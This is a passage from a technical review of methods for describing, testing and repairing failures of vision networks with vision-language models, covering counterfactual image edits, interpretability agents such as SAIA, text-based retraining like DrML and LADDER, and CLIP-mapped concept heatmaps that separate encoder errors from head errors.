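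The natural way to test a description is to look for counterexamples, which are images that fit the description but that the network got right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve these deliberately, since most existing tools retrieve images similar to those that already support the user's hypothesis. Several of the students had asked for something like this, including one who wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset while writing the description, to see how good it was.

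### What carries over to descriptions written by a VLM

People wrote the hypotheses in this study, so 51% is not an error rate for VLMs. A good VLM may well be better than a hurried student at finding what 20 images have in common. But the counterexamples are missing from the sample, and a VLM shown only the 20 giraffes has no more information about the other 235 than the students had. Better VLMs should therefore produce descriptions that fit the sample better but are not much more likely to be correct.

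The students disagreed because several sentences can fit the same group. This is also true when a VLM writes the sentences, so the problem probably carries over in part. If the VLM returns only one sentence, the user never sees the alternatives.

Some automatic methods, such as GH-ESD, avoid this problem by checking a description against a wider set of images. The definition by Csurka and colleagues also requires a description to be correct, not just to fit well.

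In their results on the ACDC driving images, the sentences about fog and rain passed the test of fit but were still wrong under the definition, because the segmentation network's average in those conditions was not far enough below its overall average.

Whether fog counts as a failure depends on the network's average across the whole dataset. ACDC consists largely of difficult conditions, which presumably lower that average. With more clear days in the dataset, the average would be higher and fog might have counted as a failure. An engineer who reads "the network does not fail in fog" needs to know what fog was compared with.

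The check can also be wrong. The two VLMs that matched sentences to images were 83% accurate but missed 62% of the true fits. If both figures cover the same image-sentence pairs, at most about 27% of the pairs were true fits, because with any more, the misses alone would have pushed accuracy below 83%. Answering "no" every time would then have been right at least 73% of the time, so 83% is not a strong result.

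When VLMs miss images that fit a description, the effect on the test depends on which images they miss. If they overlook trams at random, the network's average on trams becomes noisier but not systematically wrong. If they mostly overlook trams that are dark or far away, the easy images remain, so the network looks better on trams than it is and a correct description may fail the test.

### Testing the explanation of a single error

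The tests described so far need a group of images to average over. To find out why the network got one particular image wrong, a user can instead change the suspected cause in that image and see whether the prediction changes. The edited image is a counterfactual: it shows what the camera would have seen if one thing had been different.

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) describes a tool for tracking tests that developers run by hand to check their hypotheses about a network's errors. A developer who suspects that a network has trouble with clear glasses can take a photograph of someone wearing them, darken the frames, upload the result and record whether the output changed as expected. The tool shows the share of edits that changed the output as expected, which gives a rough idea of how good the hypothesis is.

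*NEMO*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces both a benchmark for explanations of single errors and a method, SciTX, that automates this kind of experiment. SciTX uses generative VLMs and has four stages:

1. Observation: it retrieves images that contrast with the misclassified one.
2. Hypothesis: it generates several possible explanations of the error.
3. Experiment: for each explanation, it makes a counterfactual change and runs the classifier again.
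4. Conclusion: it selects the explanation whose change moves the prediction most towards the correct class.

A natural way to measure that movement is

shift = P(correct class | edited image) − P(correct class | original image)

Here is an invented example, in which a classifier takes a school bus on a winter road for a snowplough and gives "school bus" a probability of only 0.15:

| Hypothesis | Edit | New probability of "school bus" | Shift |
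|---|---|---|---|
| The road is covered in snow | Replace the snow with dry asphalt | 0.75 | +0.60 |
| The bus faces the camera | Show the bus from the side | 0.55 | +0.40 |
| The headlights are on | Switch them off | 0.20 | +0.05 |

SciTX would choose the snow. A VLM given only the picture might have produced the same answer, but it could not have checked it. The experiment uses the target network itself to form the explanation, which partly answers the objection that a second model has no access to how the network reaches its prediction.

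SciTX generates its hypotheses, so it can also describe failures that are not on a prepared list. It outperformed both methods that pick from a fixed list of error sentences and baselines extended with generative VLMs. In a study, AI practitioners ranked its explanations first.

The observation stage makes sense because comparing images can help a VLM find the problem. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) studied images on which a vision model was likely to be unreliable, for instance because of wrong brightness, noise or pixelation. Multimodal models explained the problem much better when they were also given an altered version of the image on which the vision model was likely to be reliable.

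Choosing the largest shift always selects one of the hypotheses, even if none of them is right, so a user should also check how large the shift was. The result also applies only to a single image. Removing the snow may correct this prediction even if the classifier recognises most other buses in snow. Finding out whether it does requires the kind of test that Johnson and colleagues used.

### When an edit changes more than one thing

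The test depends on edits that change only the intended feature. Asking the image editor to show the bus from the side makes it redraw the whole vehicle. Image generators tend to draw typical objects, so the new bus may be easier to recognise whatever its angle. Even the snow edit could sharpen the outline of the bus or make the picture less bright. Larger changes have more chances to improve recognition, so choosing by the largest shift could favour sweeping edits over precise ones.

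Experimenters can guard against this in a few fairly easy ways. They can make an edit of similar size that leaves the suspected cause in place, such as redrawing the road with the snow still on it. If that also raises the probability of "school bus", the redrawing is at least partly responsible. They can repeat an edit several times, since an image editor gives a slightly different result each time. They can also reverse the edit by adding snow to images of buses that the classifier recognised. If snow is the cause, the classifier should label some of those buses as snowploughs.

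Someone still has to check that each edit made the intended change. Work on VLMs' explanations of their own answers faces the same problem. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, treat such an explanation as a hypothesis that an image edit can refute. If the explanation mentions seagulls in the picture, one can replace them and ask the VLM again. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds explicit checks to this kind of test. One example compares the original and edited pictures to verify that pigeons have replaced the seagulls. A model must also check whether a changed answer follows from all the edits together or is unrelated to them.

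Using a VLM for these checks is convenient but risky, because edited images are often unusual and VLMs tend to report what is usual. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) measured this with pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Across 16 VLMs, average accuracy at counting the altered feature fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, mostly because the models gave the normal number. People scored 97.5% on the altered images.

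Also showing the VLM the original image doesn't reliably solve this. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models both images and asked them to compare the relevant feature. In several domains, the models still often answered according to what such objects normally look like, and in some cases the comparison made this worse. A second image may help a VLM notice noise or bad lighting, as in the work on low competency, but an engineer can't rely on it to reveal a small change to an object. It is probably worth having a person check the few edits that decide an important conclusion.

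### A language model as grader

*NEMO* uses a language model to score explanations by whether they describe the factor behind the failure. This allows free text to be graded at scale, but the scores depend on the benchmark having identified the right factor, since comparing an explanation with a reference answer can't detect an error in the reference. Suppose the reference answer for the school bus is "snow", but the bus is also partly outside the frame. An explanation that mentions the framing would lose marks, even if showing the whole bus would also have corrected the prediction. A vague answer such as "unusual surroundings" might pass. The grader may also have biases of its own.

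The practitioners' ranking is evidence that doesn't depend on the language model. But people can prefer an explanation because it is clear or plausible, and the students' hypotheses often fit their images well but were wrong about the network. A stricter test is to use an explanation to predict how the network will respond to new images, then check the prediction by running the network.

### Agents that run their own experiments

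Interpretability agents test descriptions through repeated experiments. MAIA, a 2024 agent originally built on GPT-4V, receives a question about a vision network and writes short Python programs that test the network on real, edited and generated images. It revises its hypotheses after each experiment. To limit confirmation bias, one of its tools describes images without access to the current hypotheses.

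*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* presents a successor, SAIA, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looks for features that a network relies on. SAIA's main addition is a test of its own conclusion:

1. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should get high scores if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should get low scores.
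2. An image generator produces the 20 images, and the target network scores them.
3. If the two average scores are too close together, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round of experiments.

In one run, SAIA first concluded that a network gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. In the test images, scores were high when a child was playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the maximum of ten rounds costs about $3.

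To test the agent's descriptions, the researchers built 130 object recognisers that were designed to rely on particular features, covering 18 types of reliance. In each, one model detects the object and another checks for a feature, such as a beach in the background. If the feature is missing, the recogniser's score drops. Because the researchers know which feature each recogniser relies on, they can compare it with the agent's description.

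The main metric was the share of new generated images for which a description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA did better on this metric than a version of MAIA with the same tools and language model, and than a method that only describes the highest-scoring images. But the metric closely resembles the test that SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which could give it an unfair advantage. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because SAIA still did better when the researchers ran ten MAIA-style agents independently and kept the description that scored highest on the metric itself.

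SAIA's advantage looked smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true answer. For strong reliances, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to a competitor's in about 60% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Because GPT-4 had to choose one, this result doesn't measure how often both were wrong.

Networks that rely on two features were harder to describe correctly. Five of the test networks responded fully only if both features were present, for instance a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both features in four of them, and the MAIA-style agent did so in none. In five other networks, either feature was enough. SAIA found both features in one of these and neither in three. For a network that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, its final description was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", probably because such benches are often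 made of wood.

This matters for debugging because a real network may have several shortcuts for the same object and can fall back on another after an engineer removes one. The researchers suspect that SAIA stops looking once it has found one reliance that works. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one of the many stronger language models available by late 2026 might not fix this unless the agent's instructions also make it keep looking.

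To test how SAIA handles a failing image generator, the researchers replaced its prompt with an empty one in half of the calls, so the generator returned unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for example by editing a real photograph instead. A biased generator is harder to detect because its pictures look fine. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, which makes it hard to discover that a tie detector depends on men. When the researchers set the bias deliberately, SAIA still found the detector's reliance on men every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men.

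*AnyBottle* (2026) uses an agent like MAIA to name the visual concepts inside a network, with up to 25 rounds of experiments. It instructs the agent to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time, which makes it easier to see what caused a change.

Running experiments does not always produce better descriptions, though. In a study of features in a language model rather than a vision network, *automating interpretability with agents* reports that an agent that ran experiments only matched Delphi, a method without an agent. Human experts with a full set of tools scored lower than both. Either the experts were worse at the task, or the score measured something other than how good a description was.

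Generated images also differ from what a camera records, so SAIA's researchers repeated some of their tests on real photographs. They compared the average score of images that had the suspected feature with that of images that lacked it. The networks were CLIP, whose scores are cosine similarities, and YOLOv8, an object detector:

| Network and object | Suspected feature | Generated images, with / without | Real images, with / without |
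|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |

All four differences had the same direction in real images, which supports the descriptions, but their sizes changed a lot. The difference for CLIP's teachers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, while the difference for YOLOv8's pedestrians doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Crosswalks may not explain all of that increase, because real pedestrians away from a crossing may also be further from the camera or partly hidden by parked cars. Editing the crosswalk out of the real photographs without changing the pedestrians would separate these causes.

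## Can a description of a failure be used to repair the network?

The most direct way to use a description to repair a network is to train the network on the description itself. This works if the network is a classifier on top of CLIP, which embeds images and sentences in the same space. Such a classifier can classify the embedding of "a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest" as if it were an image embedding. An engineer can therefore test and correct the classifier on a scene without having photos of it.

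### Training on sentences

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, call their version of this approach DrML. It only works if the classifier treats a caption like the image it describes, which CLIP's training doesn't guarantee. Images and captions in fact form two separate clusters in CLIP's space. The difference between an image embedding x and the embedding y of its caption is the modality gap, g = x − y. A linear classifier with weights w gives the image the score

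w · x = w · y + w · g

so the image and the caption get the same score if w · g = 0. The researchers proved that training leads to this result under three conditions:

- The gap is the same vector for every pair.
- The gap is at right angles to all the image embeddings.
- In all directions other than the gap's, the image embeddings average to zero.

The proof covers linear classifiers trained to minimise squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Weights in the direction of the gap do not affect predictions for images, so the penalty drives them to zero.

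Real embeddings meet the conditions only roughly. On COCO, the average gap between image and caption embeddings for a class pointed in nearly the same direction as the overall average gap (cosine similarity 0.94), but the gaps of single pairs varied more (0.70). A linear classifier with an F1 score of 0.68 on photographs scored 0.54 on their captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from the image embeddings, and likewise for the captions, raised the caption score to 0.62. *Fill the Gap* (2025) reports other post-processing methods that largely remove the gap.

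To find failures, DrML combines attributes such as species and place into many sentences and measures how well the classifier does on them. On Waterbirds, it predicted an accuracy of 33% for water birds on land, and the accuracy on real images was 32%. It was much less accurate in a test with coloured shapes. For triangles in pink, a colour missing from the training data, it predicted 50%, but the classifier got 99% of the images right. Failures found through text therefore still need to be checked with images.

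To repair the classifier, the researchers continued training it on sentences about the failing groups. The table gives accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, with two other repairs for comparison. JTT trains a network twice, giving more weight the second time to the images it got wrong the first time. GroupDRO trains the network to improve on the group where it performs worst, which requires a group label for every training image.

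| Group | Before | DrML | JTT | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 32.3 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 73.7 |
| Land birds on water | 65.2 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| Water birds on water | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| Land birds on land | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 94.4 |

The sentences helped both failing groups and did little harm to the others. But JTT did slightly better on the worst group without any description. DrML's advantage is that it needs no images of the failure. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) applies a similar idea to CLIP itself, using a balanced set of sentences written by GPT-4o.

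DrML can't repair an ordinary network that has its own encoder, because such a network can't take a sentence as input. It also works poorly on features that are hard to describe in words, such as texture or orientation.

### How LADDER finds a failure

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use words to choose which images to retrain on, so their method also works for ordinary classifiers. It first looks for failures in five steps:

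1. It learns a linear map from the target network's embeddings to those of a contrastive VLM. This is CLIP for photographs, and similar models trained on medical images for X-rays and mammograms.
2. Within a class, it averages the mapped embeddings of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. The difference should point towards features that were present when the network was right and missing when it was wrong.
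3. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or radiology reports.
4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, but sees no images, and suggests features the network may rely on. For each feature, it also writes five test sentences.
5. Each image gets a score for its similarity to the average of the five test sentences. If the low-scoring images have an error rate at least 10% above that of their class, they count as a slice on which the network fails.

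One target network was a ResNet-50 that detects pneumothorax in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reports came from a different collection, since the method doesn't need a report for each X-ray. The retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o suggested that the network relied on them. The network's accuracy on pneumothorax patients was about 98% with a tube and 31% without one.

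Because LADDER describes the successes, where the tube is present, it doesn't need captions that mention a missing tube.

The language model can also combine clues. In an artificial dataset, one class almost always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, and LADDER identified the relative position of the boxes as the shortcut. When given patient records instead of reports, LADDER found a 19.5% accuracy gap between breast cancer patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

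### How LADDER repairs it

Repairing the network requires knowing which images have the feature. LADDER converts each similarity score into a probability and labels the feature as present if the probability exceeds 0.5. As described, this rule would label almost every image as having the feature, because CLIP's similarity scores are usually a little above zero and so convert to probabilities above 0.5. The scores presumably need to be centred first.

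LADDER then uses these stand-in labels to build a balanced set from held-out images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the held-out X-rays look like this:

| | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 800 | 200 |
| No pneumothorax | 50 | 950 |

Of the X-rays with a tube, 94% show a pneumothorax, so the network can use the tube to predict the disease. Keeping only 50 X-rays from each cell lowers that share to 50%, and the tube no longer helps predict the disease. Retraining on these 200 X-rays should make the network rely more on signs of the disease itself.

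LADDER retrains only the head, with a separate one for each suspected feature. For a new image, it uses the head whose feature best matches the image.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the repair on Waterbirds, CelebA, the NIH X-rays and two mammogram collections, RSNA and VinDr. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrity faces, where blond men are rare. The target networks were EfficientNet-B5s for the mammograms and ResNet-50s for the other datasets. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. For the medical images, this group is the patients who have the disease but lack the feature that signals it, such as a chest tube.

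| Dataset | Before | CRT | JTT | GroupDRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 79.7 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 62.2 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| NIH | 60.3 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| RSNA | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| VinDr | 45.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

CRT retrains the head with equal weight on each class and uses no information about groups. DFR retrains the head on held-out data balanced with true group labels. LADDER did best on every dataset, even though its group labels were guesses.

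The starting figure of 60.3% for NIH doesn't match the 31% reported for patients without tubes, possibly because the group was defined by LADDER's similarity scores for one figure and by annotations for the other.

The repair lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 94.1% to 89.8% and average AUC on the medical datasets by about one point or less. It raised average accuracy on Waterbirds.

Having several heads helps when a network has several shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a dataset with two misleading clues (the background and a nearby object), accuracy dropped by 69.2 points when both pointed to the wrong class. LADDER reduced the drop to 3.8 points, though average accuracy also fell, from 96.4% to 92.2%. Replacing GPT-4o with other language models from 2024 made little difference to the repairs.

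### What a successful repair proves

If a description is right, a repair based on it should help the group it names. But retraining on better-balanced data could produce the same improvement even if the description is wrong. The CRT column shows how much retraining can help without any description. On CelebA, CRT gained 25.1 points, compared with 26.7 for LADDER. On Waterbirds, NIH and VinDr, it gained about half as much as LADDER, and on RSNA it gained nothing.

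*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) investigated why retraining the head helps by varying the balance of groups in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only if the groups were better balanced in the retraining data than in the original data. Giving each class equal weight often makes the groups more balanced. In CelebA, for example, blond people are the rarer class, so images of blond men count for more, as do images of blond women.

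Waterbirds is an especially misleading test. Its validation images are better balanced than its training images, so retraining on the validation images can help even if the description is wrong.

LADDER's lead over DFR is also hard to attribute to its descriptions. Hill and colleagues argue that DFR is probably an upper limit for methods that retrain the head without true group labels. LADDER exceeded DFR by 14.4 points on VinDr, so something besides balancing the known groups must have contributed. Possible causes include LADDER's separate heads and a poorly tuned DFR baseline.

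As a control, Ghosh and colleagues applied the same repair to slices found by two other methods, Domino and Facts, and worst-group accuracy was lower with both than with their own slices. This suggests that better slices lead to better repairs. A stricter control would apply the repair to an irrelevant feature to see how much of the gain remains.

### Collecting and generating images

A description can also tell an engineer which new images to collect. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, tagged a pool of extra images and added those that matched the worst slices to the training data. As a control, they added the same number of randomly chosen images. The table gives the overall score on separate test images, averaged over five runs:

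| Task and network | Before | Random images | Images matching the slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ResNet18 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Pose estimation, RTMPose-Tiny | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Object detection, RTMDet-X | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Random images produced nearly two thirds of the improvement in classification but only an eighth in object detection. Most of the classification improvement therefore came from having more data, while the descriptions seem to have mattered much more for the detector, though images chosen only for being difficult might have worked just as well.

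If no suitable images exist, an image generator can make them. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion to edit training images to show a rare feature on which the network did badly, such as red hair. A generative VLM (Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-v1.5-7B) then checked that each image had the feature and still fitted its label, and about 70–80% passed. On a ten-class set of everyday objects, 100 of these images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1%, while 100 generic images of the same classes raised it to only 72.0%.

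They also tested a control feature that was rare but caused no unusual errors. For a classifier that recognises lipstick, yellow hair was a diagnosed failure, and red hair served as the control. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy on yellow-haired people by 5.14 points, while adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points. The LADDER experiments lack this kind of control. Adding red-haired images brought comparable gains on some other measures, including overall accuracy, so overall accuracy alone couldn't have confirmed the diagnosis.

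However, Xu and colleagues measured the improvement on the same validation images they had used to find the failures. If a group was chosen for its low accuracy, that accuracy may have been low partly by chance and would then tend to rise after any retraining, whereas red-haired people weren't chosen for low accuracy. Some groups were also small. Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, or five more correct images out of 103.

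Two 2026 papers make the new images more targeted. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* first varies several factors of a scene in a small, planned set of generated images and works out how much each factor contributes to the errors. If the network handles a factor poorly, it gets varied new examples. If it relies on a factor it should ignore, it gets pairs of images that differ only in that factor.

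*RePair* (2026) edits individual images that a text-based image search model wrongly returns. For example, when a search for someone "playing chess alone" returns a picture of several players, an image editor removes the extra players. Training then uses the edited picture as a match for the search and the original as a near miss. Training on these pairs worked better than training on synthetic data made without regard to the model's errors, and needed 26–75% fewer examples.

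### When a wrong diagnosis can't help

Retraining often helps for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, but editing a network's weights directly is less likely to work if the diagnosis is wrong. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), an AI agent had to diagnose faults in vision networks and undo them by changing the weights. The researchers judged each diagnosis before they saw the repair's score. The agent repaired the network in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 with a partly correct one and none of 13 with a wrong one. It also left all 21 fault-free networks unedited.

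A successful repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis here, because wrong diagnoses never led to a repair that worked. But these diagnoses named a faulty mechanism and its location in the network, which is more specific than a description like "fails on patients without a chest tube".

A repair can fail even when the description is correct, because retraining the head works only if the encoder has learned the right features. The network may fail on patients without a tube, as described, but if the encoder discards the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, no new head can recover that line.

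## Can a vision-language model show where inside the network an error arises?

Before retraining only the head, an engineer needs to know whether the encoder has kept the information needed for classification. Hu and colleagues check this by translating the target network's embedding of an image into CLIP's space and testing whether CLIP can classify the image correctly from the translation. If it can, the encoder probably kept the information, and the error lies in the head.

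### The map between the two spaces

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a very simple translation works surprisingly well. They pass the same images through both encoders. Each image x then has an embedding f(x) from the target network and an embedding g(x) from CLIP. An affine map, which consists of a matrix M and a constant vector d, turns one into an approximation of the other. The best M and d are those that minimise

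(1/n) Σᵢ |M f(xᵢ) + d − g(xᵢ)|²

over n training images. This is ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts each of CLIP's numbers as a weighted sum of the target network's numbers plus a constant. It needs images, but no labels or captions.

A more flexible map might fit better, but it could also do some of the recognising itself, and the result would no longer reflect what the target network had represented. Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because it changes the content of the embedding very little. They also trained the map to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, instead of reproducing CLIP's embeddings. This version did about 5% better on tasks related to ImageNet but about 11% worse on unrelated ones, presumably because it discarded information that wasn't needed for the ImageNet classes.

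With the standard map, networks that never saw text in training can classify images using captions. On a task with 17 broad classes, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. A mapped ResNet-50 could detect 28 attributes, such as wheels, with an average AUC of 0.8. It did best on parts of objects and worst on colours. Most networks were barely better than chance at recognising digits, so some concepts are lost in the mapping or were never in the embedding.

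### Comparing concepts

A concept needs a vector in CLIP's space too. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, insert its name into dozens of caption templates, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's embeddings of the captions. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine similarity between this average and the mapped embedding. The statement "wheels > ears" is true for an image x if

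cos(M f(x) + d, wheels) > cos(M f(x) + d, ears)

The comparison needs no cut-off, and it reduces the effect of the modality gap, which shifts both scores by about the same amount.

Mangal and colleagues combine such comparisons in a small specification language, Con_spec. Its statements can refer to concept comparisons and to the predicted class, and can join these with "and", "or" and "not". For example,

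predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

means that whenever the network predicts "truck", wheels are more strongly present in its embedding than ears. A longer statement could require the network to answer "truck" or "car" for any image that has wheels and looks metallic but has no ears.

Mangal and colleagues tested the language on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as truck, ship and frog. Annotators had marked attributes in each photograph, and the tests used 18 of these as concepts. A concept counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons that should hold for trucks, and 522 across all ten classes.

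The target network was a ResNet18 with an encoder trained on ImageNet and a head fine-tuned on RIVAL10. Its map to CLIP had an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Predicting the average embedding every time would give an R² of 0.

### Proving a property of the head

Checking "wheels > ears" on a test set covers only the images in that set. Mangal and colleagues also tried to prove such statements for whole regions of possible embeddings. This is feasible because the predicted class and the concept strengths depend on the image only through its embedding. The proof therefore doesn't need to include the encoder, which is by far the largest part of the network, but only the head and the map, which are both linear here.

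To prove that predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, a solver searches for a counterexample, an embedding w that the head classifies as a truck even though ears are stronger than wheels. The embedding must satisfy four conditions:

1. Each of its 512 values lies within given bounds: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. "Truck" gets the highest score: (A_truck − A_k) · w + (b_truck − b_k) ≥ 0 for every other class k, where A and b are the head's weights and constants.
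3. The map takes it to z = Mw + d in CLIP's space.
4. Ears beat wheels by a margin ε: z · ears / |ears| ≥ z · wheels / |wheels| + ε.

All four conditions are linear in z. Cosine similarity itself is not, because it divides by the length of z, but this length appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Finding the w with the largest ε is therefore a linear program, a standard type of problem that the solver handled within seconds. If the largest ε is negative, no counterexample exists and the property holds throughout the region. If it is positive, its size indicates how badly the property can fail.

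The bounds should enclose the embeddings of realistic photographs and nothing else, but nobody knows how to describe that set exactly. Mangal and colleagues instead used boxes that run, for each of the 512 values, from the smallest to the largest value among the images that the network classifies as trucks. Such a box also contains embeddings that no photograph would produce. If embeddings had only two values, images at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would give a box that also includes (0, 1) and (1, 0). With 512 values, there are far more such combinations.

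An engineer learns more from a proof than from a counterexample, because a proof covers every image whose embedding falls inside the box, including images nobody has tested, while a counterexample may not correspond to any image.

The properties held only in small regions. Violations were less severe when the box enclosed only correctly classified trucks, and even less severe with 11 smaller boxes, each enclosing trucks with similar neuron activations. Every property held in two of these smaller boxes, but each of the two contained only one valid embedding, so the proofs covered no more than a test on a single image.

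A proof also relies on the map and on CLIP's concept vectors. If CLIP's vector for "wheels" mostly captures roads, the mathematics is still correct, but the conclusion is about roads. The proof shows only that, within the region, the wheels concept is stronger than the ears concept whenever the head predicts "truck", not that the head uses wheels to recognise trucks.

### Building a semantic heatmap

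Even when a comparison doesn't hold everywhere, it is useful to know how often it holds. Hu and colleagues record this in a semantic heatmap. Suppose that four photographs of trucks have the following concept strengths (the numbers are invented):

| Photograph | Wheels | Metallic | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

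Wheels are stronger than ears in A, B and C but not in D, so "wheels > ears" holds for 75% of the photographs. Doing the same for every pair produces the heatmap, in which each cell is the share of photographs where the row's concept is stronger than the column's:

| | Wheels | Metallic | Ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | – | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Metallic | 0.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Ears | 0.25 | 0.00 | – |

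With 18 concepts, the heatmap has 324 cells. The 18 on the diagonal compare a concept with itself, and the rest form mirrored pairs whose values add up to 1, so there are 153 distinct comparisons.

The ResNet18 correctly classified 474 of the 502 trucks in the RIVAL10 test set. In the heatmap for these 474, most of the 72 expected comparisons held for most images. The exceptions were "metallic > tail" and comparisons involving text, such as "text > tail". Hu and colleagues conclude that the network has trouble recognising text. However, Mangal and colleagues had found the same weakness when they computed concept strengths from CLIP's own embeddings, without using the ResNet18. The problem may therefore lie in CLIP or in its vector for "text". Before attributing a weakness to the target network, it is useful to check whether a heatmap of CLIP's own embeddings shows the same weakness.

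To compare two groups of images, such as correctly and incorrectly classified trucks, Hu and colleagues subtract one heatmap from the other and take the absolute value of each cell. Large values in this differential heatmap point to concepts that the encoder represents differently in the two groups. They also use heatmaps for live monitoring, comparing each new image with heatmaps of earlier successes and failures.

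### Telling encoder errors from head errors

To locate an error, Hu and colleagues use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier and run it twice on the image. CLIP first uses its own embedding of the image, and then the target network's embedding after the map has translated it. The method gives a verdict only if CLIP is right when it uses its own embedding:

- If CLIP gives a different answer from the mapped embedding, the method counts an **encoder error**, because the target network's embedding seems to lack the right information.
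- If CLIP gives the same correct answer, the method counts a **head error**, because the information seems to be there and the head still chose the wrong class.

For one misclassified ship, CLIP classified the mapped embedding as "frog", so the error was in the encoder. For another, CLIP classified the mapped embedding as "ship" but the network had predicted "dog", so the error was in the head. When both parts are wrong for the same image, the method counts an encoder error, since a new encoder would require a new head anyway.

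The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, an error rate of just over 3%. CLIP classified 145 of them correctly from its own embeddings. Of these 145, 61 (42%) were encoder errors and 84 (58%) were head errors. The other 18 were not assigned to either category.

Adversarial images gave a very different result. Hu and colleagues changed every test image slightly to fool the network, and its accuracy fell to zero. About 93% of the errors were encoder errors. This is plausible because pixel changes reach the head only by altering the embedding. In the heatmap for trucks, "rectangular > horns" held about as often as before, but "wheels > tail" was much less stable. Most comparisons relevant to trucks were unstable.

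For ordinary errors, the heatmaps are weaker evidence of where the error arises than they seem. The network misclassified 28 trucks. Of the 22 usable cases, eight were encoder errors and 14 were head errors. The average difference from the heatmap of correctly classified trucks was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. Hu and colleagues expected the encoder errors to differ more, since a faulty encoder should disturb more of the concept comparisons.

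But the groups are very small. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about 1.3 times as large for eight images as for 14. The observed differences have a ratio of 1.5, so chance could account for much of that. The comparison is also partly circular, because the concept strengths come from the same mapped embeddings used to attribute errors to the encoder.

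The individual cells may still suggest where to look. For the encoder errors, ten of the 72 expected comparisons differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and eight of these involved wheels or text. An engineer could then collect more photographs of trucks with visible wheels or lettering. But with only eight images, just two of them can produce a difference of 0.25.

### A check by deliberate damage

Nobody knows the true location of the 145 errors, so Hu and colleagues also tested the method on faults they introduced themselves by replacing a few of the network's weights with random numbers, either in the encoder or in the head. ResNet18's encoder contains four groups of layers called residual blocks, and in a further test they damaged only the third block.

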